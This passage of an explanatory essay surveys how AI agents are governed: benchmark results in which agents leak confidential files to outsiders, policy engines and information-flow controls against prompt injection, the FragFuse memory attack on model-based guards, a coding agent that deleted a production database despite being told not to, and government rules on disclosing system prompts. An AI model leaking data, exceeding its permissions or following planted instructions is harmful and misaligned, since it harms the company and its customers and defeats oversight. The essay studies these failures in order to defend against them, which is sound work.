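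Their test set, PhantomPolicy, has 60 risky cases and 60 permitted ones, set in a simulated company with 30 contacts and 40 documents. The risky cases fall into eight categories, such as sending files to someone who has left the company, or combining a confidential report with a public one in a summary for an outsider. Three of the contacts are named John Chen, and one of them is an outside lawyer who no longer works for the company. The tools return ordinary business data without policy labels.

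Wu and Gong ran five models with a system prompt that told them to be proactive and not ask unnecessary questions. They then repeated the test with the company's general rules added to the prompt, but still without the facts about particular files and people. Human reviewers read the record of every run. The table shows how many of the risky cases ended in a violation.

| Model | No policy in the prompt | Policy in the prompt |
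|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58 of 60 (97%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 59 of 60 (98%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 59 of 60 (98%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 of 60 (90%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 of 60 (93%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| All five | 286 of 300 (95%) | 122 of 300 (41%) |

The 95% shows that an agent under pressure to finish will usually do what a polite colleague asks. It does not measure disobedience, since the models had neither the rules nor the facts. The drop to 41% is more surprising, because the deciding facts were still missing. The rules probably made the models more cautious. A model that knows some documents are for HR only may hesitate before sharing a whole folder, even if it can't tell which file is the problem.

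That caution may also have prevented legitimate work, but the experiment can't show how much. On the permitted cases, the models committed 18 violations in 300 runs without the policy and 17 with it. These counts include runs in which a model did something forbidden during a permitted task, but not runs in which it refused or stalled.

In the runs without the policy, a scan of outgoing messages for dollar amounts, low percentages and words such as "salary" or "postmortem" flagged 122 of 304 violations (40%) and raised 5 false alarms. Wu and Gong built the scan as a simple reference point and note that commercial products for preventing data leaks also use classifiers and company metadata. But a better text classifier would still miss the Team Reference Sheet if nothing in the visible text showed who may read it.

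### How a policy engine decides

A policy engine has access to information that the model lacks, and it can stop an action before it happens. When the model writes a tool call, the harness sends it to the engine before running it. The engine looks up who is acting, what the agent has already done in this session, and the company's records on the people and files involved. It then applies the rules and returns a verdict. If the engine allows the call, the harness runs the tool. If the engine denies it, the harness returns a failure message to the model. Otherwise, the harness pauses for a person to decide. The engine records the verdict and updates the history for the next check.

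Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define each rule *j* as a function:

π_j(*A*, *P*_i, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

*A* is the agent's identity and registered details, *P*_i is the path of steps it has taken so far, and *s*\* is the proposed action with its inputs. Σ is the shared state, which holds facts about all the company's agents, such as which kinds of data each has opened. The output is the probability that the action would violate the rule. The function must be deterministic (the same inputs always produce the same output) so that an auditor can later reproduce the decision.

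Most practical rules return only 0 or 1. In the running example, a check for the email rule could look like this, where the first verdict reached ends the check:

```
check(action, agent, history, records, today):

    if action.tool is not "send_email":          ALLOW
    if agent has no permission to send email:    DENY

    status   = each recipient's status in records today:
               inside, exempt, outside or unknown
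    attached = the email carries an internal document
    opened   = history shows the agent opened an internal document

    if any recipient is outside, and attached:   DENY

    if any recipient is outside or unknown,
       and (attached or opened):                 ASK

    otherwise:                                   ALLOW
```

The records list Northfield as a customer and the price list as an internal document, so the engine denies the email to Dana no matter how persuasively the employee or the model argues for it. If the company held a majority stake in Northfield, Dana's status would be "exempt" and the engine would allow the same email.

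The history matters when the employee writes, "Let Dana know what we'll be charging this autumn." The assistant opens the price list and types the figures into the body of the email. The email has no attachment, but the engine has recorded that the assistant opened an internal document, so it refers the email to a person. It would also refer an email that said only "See you on Tuesday" if the assistant had opened any internal document earlier in the session.

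### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Reading a customer database and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing them in that order can leak the database. Ordinary access control gives an agent permission to use each tool, usually without checking what the agent did before. In the notation above, it uses *A* and the type of action but not the path or the shared state. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a prompt never evaluates a proposed action, so it is not a function of this kind.

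They give several rules that depend on the history. One blocks a high-risk agent from any external action unless the path contains a human approval. Another scores an external message by the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, so a message from an agent that has read level 3 material on a scale of 4 would score 0.75. A third applies to a bank that must keep its advisers and traders apart. If an advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates work to a trading agent, the violation may not appear in either agent's own history, so the engine needs the shared state to detect it.

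To make these checks, the engine can keep a few values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity so far and whether somebody has approved the action, and update them after every step. It then doesn't have to reread a long session before each action.

Graded scores are harder to use than yes-or-no rules. Kaptein and colleagues combine them into the probability that the action violates at least one rule:

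*v* = 1 − Π(1 − π_j)

If 20 rules each give an action a score of 0.05, the combined score is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, and the engine may block an action that no single rule would have stopped. The formula also treats the rules as independent, although several may respond to the same fact. Two of the three researchers work for Kyvvu, which is developing such an engine. They acknowledge that its scores currently express how serious a concern is rather than how likely a violation is. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

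Wu and Gong did test an engine, called Sentinel. It stores the company's people, documents, projects and groups as a graph. Before an outgoing action, it adds the proposed flow of data to a temporary copy of the graph and tests seven conditions. In one case, an agent reads an overview meant for partners, then an internal financial report, and then tries to email a summary of both to an outside contact. Sentinel allows both readings but blocks the email, because the summary would carry data from the internal report to an outsider.

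Sentinel blocked 267 of the 304 violations (88%) and raised 5 false alarms in 295 runs without a violation. It asked for clarification in 10 of the other 37 cases, which Wu and Gong counted as failures because a user could still have let the action through. The result shows that most of these violations can be detected once software has the missing facts. A real company should expect to catch fewer, because Sentinel had complete and correct records and the researchers who wrote its conditions also wrote the test cases.

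### Tracking where data came from

The check on the email to Dana does not establish who chose Dana as the recipient. The address is trustworthy if the employee chose it, but an attacker may have planted it if the assistant copied it from a customer's document. Two systems, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and Fides from Microsoft, therefore label data and check the labels before each tool call.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text, such as incoming emails, and extracts the values the plan needs. An ordinary software interpreter runs the plan. An instruction hidden in an email can therefore change an extracted value but can't add a step to the plan.

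A changed value can still do harm if it is the address the plan sends a file to. CaMeL's interpreter records where every value came from and who may read it. When the plan calls a tool, a policy written as a short Python function checks this information and allows or denies the call. For example, a company could block any outgoing email whose recipient address came from an outsider's message.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, which uses two kinds of label. An integrity label shows whether data is trusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two texts, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who may read both may read the result. For example, if only staff may read the price list, while staff and Dana may read a letter to Northfield, then only staff may read a summary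 of the two.

Fides can then enforce two rules. An action with real consequences may go ahead only if trusted data led to it, and data may leave only if every recipient is a permitted reader. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) calls the rule about recipients "permitted flow". In the email example, a system without this rule would send the price list to Dana because the employee's request is trusted.

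Once an ordinary agent has read an untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards is labelled untrusted, and it can no longer take any consequential action. Fides avoids this by storing untrusted data in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading them. If the planning model needs to know something about the data, an isolated model can read it and answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer lets a planted instruction influence the plan by at most one bit, which a policy may accept as harmless.

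Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks with planted instructions. With suitable policies, Fides stopped every attack. Without policy checks, every design they tested, including Fides, let practical attacks through, so separating the models must be combined with rules about what the labels permit. Under the same strict checks, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the checks switched off, the extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL also stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, with comparable task performance. The models in these tests are now old, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL will sacrifice fewer completed tasks as newer models get better at planning and writing code.

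The guarantee covers data that the agent passes on directly, but not what an observer can infer from its actions. For example, an employee might tell the agent, "If the price list shows an increase, invite Dana to a meeting." The invitation contains no prices, but a customer who knows the company's habits could guess that they are going up. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean blocking almost every outside action after the agent has read anything confidential.

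CaMeL also checks each call separately, which makes some rules hard to express. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires every incident ticket to be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. The agent breaks this rule by omitting a step, so no single tool call violates it. Their extension translates the agent's plan into a map of possible steps and tests the rule along every route before any tool runs. If a route fails, the model receives that route as feedback and can repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

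### Matching each rule to a kind of enforcement

Which of these mechanisms to use depends on the rule. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, classifies rules by how precisely somebody has stated them, and enforcement by how dependable it is. Hard enforcement is deterministic, like a password check. Soft enforcement relies on a model, so it can fail on any given occasion. Three combinations matter most:

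| Rule | Enforcement | Example | Baracaldo's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Hard | Access control on a database | Suitable |
| Vague | Soft | A trained model that detects hateful speech | Suitable, because nothing firmer exists |
| Precise | The prompt alone | "Don't change the production database" | Unsuitable, because hard enforcement was available |

Baracaldo, who works at IBM Research, calls the last combination "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her main example is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database after being clearly told not to change anything. The company could have prevented this by withholding the permission to delete, however the agent read its instructions. She finds the same approach in several research benchmarks, which put precise business rules in the prompt and measure how often models follow them.

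A judge built on a language model is the right choice for a vague rule, but it can also be attacked. Baracaldo describes an attack called FragFuse, which splits a forbidden instruction into fragments and mixes them with harmless content in an agent's memory. It defeated all three model-based guards that its developers tested.

The email rule is precise as long as the company records who is outside it and which documents are internal. Many rules have a precise part and a vague part. With the rule "Send customers only the price information they need," software can check that the recipient is a customer and that the file is a current price list, but only a person or a model can judge what the customer needs. An operator can enforce the precise part in software and leave the rest to a person or model, either of which can make mistakes.

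The engine also needs a way to determine which rules apply and which takes priority when they conflict. Suppose one rule bars an agent from sending emails, while another requires it to alert an emergency contact if a user threatens self-harm. Access control systems settle such conflicts with stated priorities, and some hospital systems let an emergency doctor override the normal restrictions on a patient's record. Many tools for language models instead apply the policy whose embedding is closest to that of the user's request, so even an exact check can give the wrong result if the search selects the wrong rule.

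*Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) measures the effect of letting fixed rules override a model's judgement across several kinds of task. It packages each policy as a versioned unit with ten parts, including the documents to search, the evidence required, the permitted verdicts, the cases a person must review and what to do when evidence is missing. An optional controller applies fixed rules to the retrieved text and can replace the model's verdict. The paper compares 13 methods on 600 policy questions, all using the same small Gemma model. The model gave the right verdict in 40.0% of cases with the policy in the prompt, and in 53.8% with the packaged policies but no controller. The table shows what the controller changed.

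| Task | Correct without the controller | Correct with the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Answering policy questions | 40.7% | 32.0% |
| Checking compliance | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Classifying risk | 70.7% | 47.3% |
| Detecting conflicts between policies | 40.7% | 100% |
| All tasks | 53.8% | 61.2% |

The controller changed 401 verdicts. It corrected 181, made 137 right ones wrong, and replaced one wrong verdict with another in 83 cases. The overall gain came entirely from the conflict-detection questions. The correct answer to all 150 of them was "needs review", so a controller that always escalated conflicts would get every one right. On the remaining questions, the controller lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues reasonably conclude that operators should use fixed rules only where a policy is explicit enough, such as when it prohibits an action outright or requires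 escalation.

The claim that the packaged policies are good at sending cases to human reviewers is weaker. The best version had an F1 score of 0.855, but sending every case to a person would score 0.86, because 453 of the 600 cases needed review. The policies were also short texts written for the study or simplified from real ones, one expert set the correct answers, and the researchers had studied the same 600 tasks while developing the controller.

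### Where external checks fail

Some rules can't be written as code without changing what they mean. For example, "Don't send anything that would embarrass a client" doesn't list the conditions that would count as embarrassing. A programmer who invents such a list will produce a narrower rule that is easier to check, and the engine would perfectly enforce that rule instead of the original.

Precise rules can also go wrong when translated into code. A programmer might implement "outside the company" as any address that doesn't end in the company's domain. That would block emails to staff at an exempt subsidiary and allow emails to a contractor with a company address. Some systems that Baracaldo reviews use a language model to translate policies into code, which is quicker, but somebody must check the result. An error in code affects every case the code covers, whereas a prompt error may affect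 only some answers. Wu and Gong attribute all 5 of Sentinel's false alarms and 24 of its 37 misses to details that its conditions didn't cover, even though its records were complete.

Real records are rarely complete. When Wu and Gong randomly deleted people and documents from the records, the share of violations that Sentinel caught fell almost in proportion to the amount deleted.

| Share of people and documents still in the records | Average share of violations caught |
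|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 87% |
| 70% | 69% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 0% | 20% |

This experiment starts at 100% rather than the main test's 88%, so the decline is more informative than the levels. Some records mattered far more than others. Deleting the outside contact with the most connections lowered the figure by 23 percentage points, and removing the labels that separate internal from external people and documents lowered it to 40%. Sentinel raised no false alarms at any level, so an operator who watched only for complaints about blocked work would not notice the gaps in the records. A safer design would ask a person whenever a record is missing, as the pseudocode does for unknown recipients, but this would cause more interruptions and would not help when a record is present but wrong.

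An action can also reach the outside world without passing through the check. The pseudocode checks only email, so an assistant that can create a public link to a file could share the price list that way. Preventing this requires a check for every tool that can send data out. An agent that can run its own programs is harder to contain, because it could write one that sends email directly. Kaptein and colleagues assume that every action in the environment passes through the engine, which the engine cannot prove, and they recommend restricting or isolating code execution where the risk is high. Sentinel checks only tool calls, so it would miss confidential figures in a chat reply.

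Some products don't let a company intervene before an agent acts. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes systems that can hold an action until somebody approves it from systems that only report it afterwards. Both can log an action as "reviewed", but only in the first kind could the reviewer have prevented it. A company that uses an outside vendor's agent may have only the second kind.

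Sentinel's check took less than a millisecond on a graph of about 100 items, compared with 1 to 10 seconds for a call to a language model, though a check that had to look up records in other systems would take longer. Human review causes larger delays. If 200 employees each triggered ten approval requests a day and a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each request, reviews would take about 17 hours a day. Reviewers under that pressure tend to approve whatever they see. The requester is also often the wrong person to ask. For example, the user who wanted to share the onboarding folder did not know that one file was off limits.

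An engine that blocks too much will also push employees to work around it. Kaptein and colleagues advise running a new rule for a while without enforcing it, and comparing what it would have blocked with what it should have blocked. The company must also decide whether all the agents stop or continue without checks when the engine breaks down. Where the law requires a guarantee, Kaptein and colleagues accept only stopping the agents.

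### What only the rules in the context can do

An engine can block an action but can't write a better one. After it blocks the email to Dana, the assistant still has to politely explain the refusal and perhaps offer the public brochure instead. Only training and the text in the context can guide that response, and the same is true of tone, level of detail, and when to ask a question before starting work. Baracaldo strongly criticizes using prompts for enforcement but doesn't object to using them for guidance, and she accepts that rules such as a ban on flattery have no deterministic alternative.

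Rules in the context can also cover cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send Northfield a brochure that staff may share with customers, but the file contains a comment insulting Northfield's director. The engine allows the email because both the recipient and the document are permitted, and its coded rule cannot detect the comment. A model that has read the brochure and an instruction to protect the company's customer relations may notice the comment and stop, though it may also miss it.

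PhantomPolicy itself supports this defence. Adding general rules to the prompt, without any of the relevant facts, cut violations on risky cases by 57%. An operator can add such rules in an afternoon, long before anyone has connected an engine to the staff directory, document store and approvals system.

Text and engine also work better together than either does alone. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the assistant would try to send the price list in 50% of cases without the rule in its context and in 0.1% of cases with it, and that the engine misses 12% of violations, as Sentinel did. Over 1,000 such requests, the expected number of emails that get through is about 60 with the engine alone, one with the rule alone, and 0.12 with both. The last figure assumes that the two fail independently, which they may not, because a wrong record about Northfield could cause errors in both. But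 a model with the rule in its context will still propose fewer forbidden actions, which means fewer blocked tasks and fewer requests for approval. It should also be less likely to try another route after a refusal, because the rule explains why the action was refused.

The records that an engine needs can also help the model with questions no engine can answer, such as how frankly to discuss a late delivery with a customer who is about to renew a contract. The model will judge this better if the harness puts the renewal in its context.

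## Laws and institutions that rely on instruction text

A company that runs its own assistant can put rules in the prompt, add a policy engine and test how well the two work together. A government agency that buys an assistant has much less access, and its officials may be able to read only the system prompt. Several governments now ask for system prompts or advise teams to document them, and developers offer models that apply an online platform's written rules to its users' posts. Both practices assume that people can tell from the instructions what the operator wants and how the system will behave. Instructions are fairly good evidence of the operator's intent but much weaker evidence of the system's behavior.

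### Why officials ask for prompts

System prompts appeal to officials and compliance officers alike because both can read them and ask for changes. A vendor can also share a system prompt without revealing the model's weights, which most commercial developers keep secret.

In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann and colleagues screened about 300 policy documents and found eight that discuss system prompts in any depth. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency is testing models that evaluate procurement applications, and it controls changes to its prompts so that it can reproduce the results. A British ethics framework tells public-sector teams to document their system prompts along with their models and data. A draft guide from Singapore proposes testing how a system prompt affects an application's behaviour, such as whether the application discloses data or blocks too much.

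Companies that keep their prompts confidential say that disclosure would expose proprietary information and help attackers. Researchers have repeatedly extracted system prompts that developers tried to hide, which weakens the argument about attackers. Still, a prompt can contain user roles and configuration details that an operator has good reason to protect. A vendor can limit this risk by showing the prompt to an agency or evaluator without publishing it.

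### What 287 papers claim

Neumann and colleagues examined whether research supports this official interest. They searched the Scopus database for work from 2022 to 2025 on text-only models and narrowed 923 records to 287 papers. From each paper they extracted statements about what system-level instructions are meant to do or actually do. They sorted these statements into eight goals and marked each one as supportive or critical. The table adds up the counts in the paper's appendix. A statement could receive more than one label, so the totals count labels rather than papers.

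| Goal | What people want from prompts | Supportive | Critical | Share critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | Fit a model to a subject, role or policy | 560 | 54 | 9% |
| Performance | Better or cheaper results | 287 | 81 | 22% |
| Implementation | Sound ways to write and maintain prompts | 198 | 61 | 24% |
| Accessibility | Control without technical training | 52 | 17 | 25% |
| Alignment | Behaviour that reflects stated values | 149 | 75 | 33% |
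| Auditability | Prompts that outsiders can check | 91 | 74 | 45% |
| Security | Protection against attacks | 105 | 148 | 58% |
| Stability | Consistent, predictable effects | 99 | 172 | 63% |

The counts suggest a clearer pattern in this literature, which Neumann and colleagues call fragmented and contradictory. Most papers that discuss adaptability agree that a prompt can change what a model does. Most of the doubts are compatible with this, because they concern whether the change is consistent and withstands attack. Of the 53 labels on whether models respond uniformly to different wordings, 52 were critical.

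Other findings do conflict. Some papers report that longer and more specific prompts improve performance, while others report that they make it worse, and the labels divide 25 to 32. The labels divide 45 to 42 on whether models respect a hierarchy of instructions. The most troubling result for auditors may be that 65 of the 104 labels on whether a prompt's effects carry over to other models, subjects or phrasings were critical. If the effects don't carry over, an auditor who approves a prompt on one model has learned little about how the same prompt will work on its successor.

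The review did not measure any model's behaviour, so the counts show what researchers have claimed rather than how often prompts work. They also mix evidence with statements of intent. For example, Yusuf, Karaarslan and Aydin, who built a question-answering system about Islam, wrote that they had taken care to write prompts that prevent offensive answers. The table counts this as supportive and gives it the same weight as a controlled experiment. Many of the 560 supportive labels for adaptability could be of this kind, since developers who describe a product usually explain what its prompt is for.

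The critical labels have a similar problem. Twenty-three of those under security come from a category for statements that prompts need protection, which could not include supportive statements. The papers also span four years of rapid change in models, and Neumann and colleagues did not analyse how the claims changed. Two people coded the papers, dividing most of the reading between them after a joint trial. The review is therefore a good guide to what researchers dispute, but the experiments on rule-following described earlier are better evidence of how often current models comply.

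### Reading intent and predicting behaviour

Neumann and colleagues conclude that people can't always infer intent from instruction text or use it to predict a model's behaviour accurately, although the policy documents assume they can do both.

The stronger objection is that people cannot reliably predict a model's behaviour from its instructions. In one of the reviewed papers, prompts that strongly encouraged or discouraged a behaviour produced it almost always or almost never. In another, Zheng and colleagues gave models personas, such as that of a helpful assistant, and found that the effect "might largely be random". Someone reading the two kinds of instruction could easily expect them to work equally well. According to a third paper, people who design assistants through prompts are "essentially operating blind" and find the problems only after release.

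Neumann and colleagues cite Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, as an example of a prompt failure that was discovered during use. They draw on a July 2025 article in *The Atlantic* about racist answers that Grok gave after an update. If instructions can contribute to such a failure, they matter, but people who can read an entire prompt can still fail to foresee its effects.

Intent is easier to read, but a prompt may not reveal it. Developers sometimes use software to write prompts, and Battle and Gollapudi found that the results could be "remarkably different" from anything a person would write. A company that knows regulators will read its prompt can also include admirable sentences that have little effect. Neumann and colleagues call this a compliance illusion, in which the text appears to satisfy a principle but the system does not satisfy it.

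An official may also see only one layer of the instructions. Suppose a reseller discloses a prompt that tells an assistant to discuss every political party in the same way, while the developer's confidential prompt tells it to avoid election topics. The reseller has been honest about its intentions, but an official who reads only its prompt will not know why the assistant refuses to discuss an election.

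These obstacles make a prompt incomplete but still useful evidence of intent. An instruction to a sales assistant to hide a cheaper product shows that somebody wanted customers not to find it, even if the model often ignores the instruction. The absence of such an instruction proves much less, because the same preference could come from training or another layer.

### American procurement rules

The United States government uses its buying power to influence how models answer. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. (OMB's later guidance and one passage of *Prompt Governance?* misprint the number as 14139.) The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows agencies to buy only models built according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty.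 "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order mentions system prompts once. It instructs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing "the LLM's system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". A vendor can therefore disclose something other than the prompt. Neumann and colleagues describe disclosure as a way to demonstrate compliance with the neutrality principle, but under the order it satisfies only the duty to be transparent about ideological judgements. Disclosing a prompt does not show that a model answers truthfully. The order also doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, and employees who use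 the chatbot can't readily see a prompt kept in a contracting officer's files.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued on 11 December, turned the order into instructions for agencies. At a minimum, an agency must request four things from a vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary document about the model, system or data
- resources that help people use the product
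- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

System prompts are not on this list, so a vendor can meet the minimum without showing them to anyone. According to Neumann and colleagues, the summary documents usually leave them out.

An agency that wants more information may ask for system prompts, especially the parts about incomplete, contradictory or disputed information. It may also ask what customisable instructions the product offers, and what prompts or filters a reseller has added. It may request accuracy and honesty scores and the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. It may also ask what the developer changed to comply with a foreign government's regulations, so a company that rewrote its prompt for European regulators might have to tell an American agency.

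Neumann and colleagues object that OMB's memo lists system prompts under training, controls and outside modifications, but not under model evaluations. They infer that OMB assumes reading the prompt is enough. This inference goes further than the memo, which lets an agency request the prompt and the bias tests together and requires agencies to give their own staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. The memo's main weakness is that it doesn't require the agency to compare the prompt with the test results, or to repeat the tests when the prompt changes. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and requiring little scrutiny of existing contracts.

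### How agencies apply the rules in late 2026

OMB's memo stays in force until 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends or ends it. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the Department of Energy (2026) has since told its contracting staff to include the requirements in their acquisition planning. Two larger buyers have taken somewhat different approaches.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, issued its own contract clause on 28 September 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared from the clause, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgements. The contractor must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that prioritises accuracy and acknowledges uncertainty.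 The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend use of the model at any time. A well-worded prompt may help show reasonable effort, but it would not protect a contractor whose model fails those tests. The clause took effect on 19 October as a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

The clause also requires the contractor to report certain changes within seven days, including changes that materially increase bias or weaken safety restrictions. The duty depends on the effect of a change, so a contractor who edits one sentence in a prompt has to test the model to know whether to report the edit. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that contractors may be responsible even when they don't control the underlying model. A contractor that builds on another company's model may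 depend on that company to tell it about changes.

The Pentagon has kept both principles. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo with three templates: a form for selecting transparency requirements, instructions for vendors and contract language. Compliance with the order and OMB's memo is mandatory, but each part of the department may adapt the wording to the risks of a purchase. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that may violate the principles. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the department can treat it as a breach of a material term. Once such a contract is running, officials can also act on the model's answers, so disclosure alone is not enough.

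### The European code of practice

The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. The Code is voluntary and helps developers of general-purpose models meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. According to Neumann and colleagues, its safety and security chapter covers advanced models that could cause large-scale harm. The chapter calls for a "model specification" that states the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt.

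The model's evaluators should also receive this specification. An evaluator who knows that a model is supposed to refuse questions about making pathogens can write questions to test whether it does. The prompt informs this testing but doesn't replace it, so a developer that only hands over the text has not fully followed the Code. Under the American order, by contrast, a vendor can meet the transparency requirement with the document alone.

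Neumann and colleagues criticise the Code for not requiring developers to keep a history of their prompts or to repeat an evaluation after changing one, so an evaluator's results can soon be out of date. They also criticise it for treating the system prompt as a single text, although the company that builds an application usually adds its own instructions to the developer's. An evaluation of the developer's model may therefore reveal little about how the finished product behaves.

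Neumann and colleagues also warn that rules about prompts can spread beyond the places that adopt them. Using one set of instructions everywhere often costs a company less than maintaining a different set for each country. If a company changes its main prompt to satisfy one government, users elsewhere may get different answers because of a rule their own legislators never considered.

### Moderation by prompt

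Online platforms have rules about what users may post, but must apply them to far more posts than people can read. A platform can now put its rules in a prompt and ask a language model whether each post breaks them, a method researchers call policy-as-prompt. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy the developer wrote, labels a post and explains the decision. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) examines this method.

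The method could spare human moderators from reading large amounts of disturbing material. It also lets a platform change a rule by editing a sentence instead of retraining a classifier, though somebody still has to write the new wording carefully and test it on real posts, which takes time. The platform's policy also remains subject to the model developer's instructions and training.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues argue that a more accurate model would not solve every problem, because moderators do more than match posts to rules. On a large commercial platform, policy specialists draft guidelines, and moderators and outside experts test them against difficult cases. With policy-as-prompt, the result has to fit into a text written for a machine. The platform may then spend more effort on finding wording that the model interprets correctly and less on explaining the rule to the people who must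 follow it.

Communities that moderate themselves could lose even more. Volunteers on a cycling forum that bans advertising might still let a retired mechanic regularly link to a repair guide he sells for a small sum, because he has helped members for years. A model given only the rule would probably remove the link. The volunteers could add an exception to the prompt, but over time they might rewrite their rules to suit the model's mistakes. They would also handle fewer cases themselves and would lose some of the local knowledge they used to make such exceptions.

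To appeal, the mechanic also needs to know which rule the forum applied and to reach somebody who can overturn the decision. The model can produce an explanation, but sending the same post back to the same model with the same prompt is not an independent review. Moderators may also refuse to show him the prompt because they fear spammers would use it to avoid detection. The model could then end up applying rules that differ from the written ones the community's members can read.

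A model can't take responsibility for removing the post either. Neumann, Turk and colleagues conclude that models should only assist human decisions or add to human discussion, and that users should be able to contest the outcome. This is practical for a small forum but expensive for a platform with millions of posts a day. Such a platform could let the model hide obvious spam and have people decide disputed posts and appeals, which keeps a person responsible where a mistake matters most. The paper is a short argument with no experiments, so its predictions about communities are plausible but untested. It also doesn't compare the model's errors with those of tired or poorly trained human moderators.

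### Using disclosed prompts as evidence

Supporters of disclosure can accept most of these criticisms and still want to see the prompt. Neumann and colleagues also accept disclosure, provided that it is the starting point for an evaluation and doesn't replace evidence of behaviour. Prompts and tests provide different information, and each helps in interpreting the other.

Suppose an agency tests a chatbot with 200 pairs of requests that differ only in the party of the politician they mention. The chatbot refuses 6 requests about one party and 40 about the other. The test shows a difference in treatment but not its cause. If the disclosed prompt tells the model to avoid criticising the second party, the agency has strong evidence that somebody intended the difference. It can then ask the vendor to remove that instruction and repeat the test. If refusals about the second party fall from 40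 to 8, the instruction caused most of the difference. If they stay near 40, the cause is probably the model's training, a filter or another layer of instructions.

If the prompt instead tells the model to treat all parties alike, the results show that the instruction is failing. The vendor's stated intention may affect how the agency responds, but it doesn't excuse the result. Without the test, an official who read that prompt would have approved the chatbot.

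The prompt can also help testers choose what to test. They can't test every subject, and might never think to ask about a particular trade dispute unless they saw a sentence about it in the instructions. But they also need to test subjects the prompt doesn't mention, because many of a model's habits come from training.

The comparison remains valid only if the agency knows which prompt was running during the test and when it changed. Neumann and colleagues recommend that operators keep versions of their prompts, record the reason for each change, and set thresholds that a prompt must meet before release. They also recommend testing the layers of instructions together. The agency should confirm that the disclosed prompt is the one in use, since a vendor could show officials one text and run another. It could require the vendor to log the prompt with each test, or it could run the tests on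 the deployed product and look for answers that the disclosed prompt doesn't explain.
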